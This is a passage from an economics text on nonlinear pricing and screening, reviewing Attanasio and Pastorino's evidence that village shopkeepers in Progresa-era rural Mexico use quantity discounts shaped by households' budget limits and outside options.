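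Here the regulator and the firm's alternative buyers value a unit equally because both can trade at the world price, so the reservation quantity equals the first best for every type. In the earlier family of fixed costs, that happened at only one value of the curvature. The firm's freedom to leave removes a distortion. If the firm could not move and had a reservation utility of zero, a regulator who put no weight on its profit and thought the two types equally likely would cut the inefficient firm's output from 4 to 3.

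### Shops in poor villages

Attanasio and Pastorino study whether shopkeepers in rural Mexico screen their customers. Their data come from the evaluation of Progresa, a programme that began in 1997 and paid cash to poor families whose children attended school and health clinics. The payments averaged about a quarter of household income.

The evaluation covered 506 small localities in seven states. The programme started in 320 randomly chosen localities in mid-1998 and in the other 186 in December 1999. Every household reported how much of each of 36 foods it had bought in the past week and what it had paid. Attanasio and Pastorino use five rounds of surveys between 1998 and 2003 and concentrate on rice, kidney beans and sugar, because most households buy them and their quality varies little. The median locality had one or two shops, depending on the round. Since some households shop in neighbouring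 localities, the main estimates treat each municipality as a market.

Doubling the quantity bought lowers the price per kilo by about 20% for rice, 12% for beans and 13% for sugar. In the standard model, such discounts mean that almost everyone buys less than the first-best quantity, and that the smallest buyers, who tend to be the poorest, are furthest below it.

### Why a tight budget resembles an outside option

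In the standard model, households can pay whatever a good is worth to them. Attanasio and Pastorino instead assume that each household must get enough calories to live on, which limits what it can spend on any one good.

Suppose a household has 100 pesos a week. Without beans, it would need 70 pesos' worth of other food, and each kilo of beans reduces that by 5 pesos, so it can pay at most 30 + 5q pesos for q kilos of beans. The participation constraint also limits the price, because a household with an outside option worth ū(θ) will pay no more than v(θ, q) − ū(θ).

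They prove that the two kinds of ceiling can lead to the same menu. Start with the seller's optimal menu when households have outside options but no budget limits. That menu is also optimal when households have budget limits and a common outside option if

- every household can afford its contract,
- the households that earn no rent would be spending exactly their limit, and
- for those households, one more unit raises the limit by as much as it raises their willingness to pay.

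The proof uses the same γ for the budget constraints as for the participation constraints. This adds one term to the seller's first-order condition, the shadow cost of a household's budget constraint multiplied by the difference between the two increases in the third condition. The term is zero for every household, because the shadow cost is zero for households with money to spare and the difference is zero for the others. The same menu and the same γ therefore solve both problems.

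The third of these conditions is fairly demanding, though Attanasio and Pastorino call them mild. In the example, a household at its limit would have to value its last kilo of beans at exactly 5 pesos, the amount that kilo saves it on other food. Attanasio and Pastorino also need income and taste to rise together, so that a single number can still describe each household.

### Recovering the multiplier from prices

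To estimate the model, Attanasio and Pastorino assume that a household of type θ values q units at θν(q), where ν is common to everyone in the village. The first-order condition for γ from the general theory then becomes

(T′(q) − c)/T′(q) = (γ − G)/(θg),

where T′(q) is the price of one more unit and c is the seller's marginal cost. As before, households buy less than the first best where γ exceeds G and more where it is smaller.

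Prices and quantities identify much of this. Households with higher θ buy more, so G(θ), the share of types up to θ, equals the share of households that buy no more than type θ does. The slope of the price schedule is T′. Each household buys until θν′(q) = T′(q), so how fast θ rises from one buyer to the next depends on T′ and on the curvature of ν. Once that curvature is known, the data determine both c and γ.

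For example, suppose marginal cost is 10 pesos, the median household pays 12 for its last kilo, and θg is 1.5. The margin is a sixth of the price, so γ − G = 0.25. Since G is 0.5 at the median, γ = 0.75. In the standard model, γ would be 1 and the household would pay 15. The lower price means the seller also has to worry about losing households that buy more than the median.

Attanasio and Pastorino give γ a flexible S-shaped (logistic) form rather than assuming a curvature for ν. They estimate γ together with marginal cost, separately for each good in each municipality.

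### Who buys too much and who would lose from a single price

The mean estimate of γ is 0.71 for rice, 0.79 for beans and 0.80 for sugar. Attanasio and Pastorino reject the standard model, in which γ is 1 for every buyer, in nearly all municipalities. They reject it because unit prices fall fastest among the smallest purchases, while the distribution of quantities bends most among medium-sized ones, and a constant γ cannot account for both.

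They then compare actual prices with a hypothetical rule requiring the seller to charge everyone the same price per kilo. The table gives the percentage of households in each group, ordered by estimated taste within each municipality.

| | Lowest 5% | 5–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice: buy more than the first best | 1 | 3 | 6 | 30 | 87 |
| Rice: better off with a single price | 80 | 88 | 81 | 88 | 96 |
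| Rice: excluded by a single price | 20 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 1 |
| Beans: buy more than the first best | 0 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 70 |
| Beans: better off with a single price | 30 | 24 | 27 | 23 | 55 |
| Beans: excluded by a single price | 70 | 75 | 71 | 71 | 18 |
| Sugar: buy more than the first best | 3 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 91 |
| Sugar: better off with a single price | 55 | 45 | 47 | 42 | 77 |
| Sugar: excluded by a single price | 45 | 55 | 52 | 52 | 10 |

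Roughly a quarter to a third of households buy more than the first best. Most of them are large buyers, whom the seller keeps by selling the last kilo below cost. Few households in the bottom half buy too much, so the standard prediction of underconsumption still holds for the poorest.

Most households would gain from a single price for rice, but only about a third would gain from one for beans. Attanasio and Pastorino attribute the difference to demand. Buyers of rice respond more to price, so a seller restricted to a single price would keep it low. For beans and sugar, the seller would charge a high price and lose many of the less keen buyers.

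In the bottom three quarters of the distribution, nearly all the households that fail to gain from a single price are ones it would exclude. The argument that quantity discounts help the poor therefore depends on the predicted exclusion, which is the least certain part of the exercise. Exclusion depends on each household's reservation utility, which can be inferred from prices only for households that earn no rent. For the others, Attanasio and Pastorino have to assume a value, usually the utility of the next-lower type. They report similar results when they instead set every household's reservation utility to its current utility.

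The harm from exclusion also depends on why a household earned no rent. If the seller was only matching the household's best alternative, the household loses nothing by taking that alternative. If the household was spending all it could afford, being priced out could hurt it badly. The equivalence proof shows that both cases can produce the same prices, so it is impossible to tell from prices alone which one applies.

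### What the cash transfers did to prices

Earlier studies of Progresa found no effect on average food prices, and Attanasio and Pastorino confirm this. But they also find that quantity discounts increased in the villages that received the programme.

| Good | Fall in unit price when quantity doubles, without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 18.2% | 20.3% |
| Beans | 10.6% | 12.7% |
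| Sugar | 10.3% | 13.5% |

In the budget model, prices respond to transfers. If every household's budget limit binds and each receives 20 pesos, the seller can raise the price of every bundle by 20 pesos without changing anyone's choice. Progresa gave more to poorer households, which buy less. With such transfers, the model predicts that some households will buy more and pay more in total, but pay a lower price for the last unit. Without budget limits, income would affect the seller's prices only if it changed the households' outside options.

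This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the government chose at random which localities would start first. The remaining localities joined in December 1999, so only the first three of the five survey rounds allow a comparison between villages with and without the programme.

The evidence on how the transfers worked is weaker. When Attanasio and Pastorino add the inverse hazard rate of quantities, (1 − G)/g computed from each locality's purchases, to the price regression, the programme's separate effect on the slope almost disappears. They conclude that the programme changed prices by changing the distribution of purchases. But they add the square of log quantity in the same step, which may account for part of the change. The inverse hazard rate also determines margins in the standard model, so this result supports screening in general rather than countervailing incentives in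 particular.

### How far the estimates go

The rejection of the standard model depends on how well the method measures marginal prices and costs. Attanasio and Pastorino have no data on shopkeepers' costs, so they infer them from prices. They also fit a price schedule in which the marginal price is a fixed fraction of the unit price. Suppose a shopkeeper charged 1 peso per sale, to cover the time it takes, plus 10 pesos per kilo. The marginal price would be 10 pesos for everyone, but in the fitted schedule it would fall with quantity, and they would attribute the fall to screening. A fixed charge per sale would not explain why the discounts grew with the transfers, though.

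Some of the estimated tastes are also implausible. The lowest type is fixed at 1, and for rice the median type is about 1,300 and the 90th percentile has more than 40 digits. For the comparisons in the first table above, Attanasio and Pastorino drop the municipalities with the most extreme estimates and cap the top tenth of types in the rest. The model's R² is above 0.92 for each good, but this is little reassurance because it measures how well the estimates satisfy the equation that produced them.

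Even if the estimates are right, they do not show that rent is U-shaped. A γ below 1 means that participation or budget constraints bind for some households other than the least keen. A U-shape also requires the least keen households to earn rent, so γ must be 0 for them. The logistic form can approach 0 but never reach it, and three quarters of the estimated values are above 0.43 for rice and above 0.6 for beans and sugar.

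The exclusion of intermediate types cannot appear in the estimates, because Attanasio and Pastorino assume that every household takes part in the market. They assume this because these foods keep well, so a household that bought none in a given week may have had some left. In the median locality, 41% of households ate no rice in the week before the survey, and 13% ate no beans. Some of these households may never buy from the local shop at its prices, but a survey of one week's purchases cannot distinguish them from households that usually do. The exclusion that Attanasio and Pastorino predict under a single price is not concentrated in the middle either. For beans, it affects about 70% of households in every group below the top quarter.
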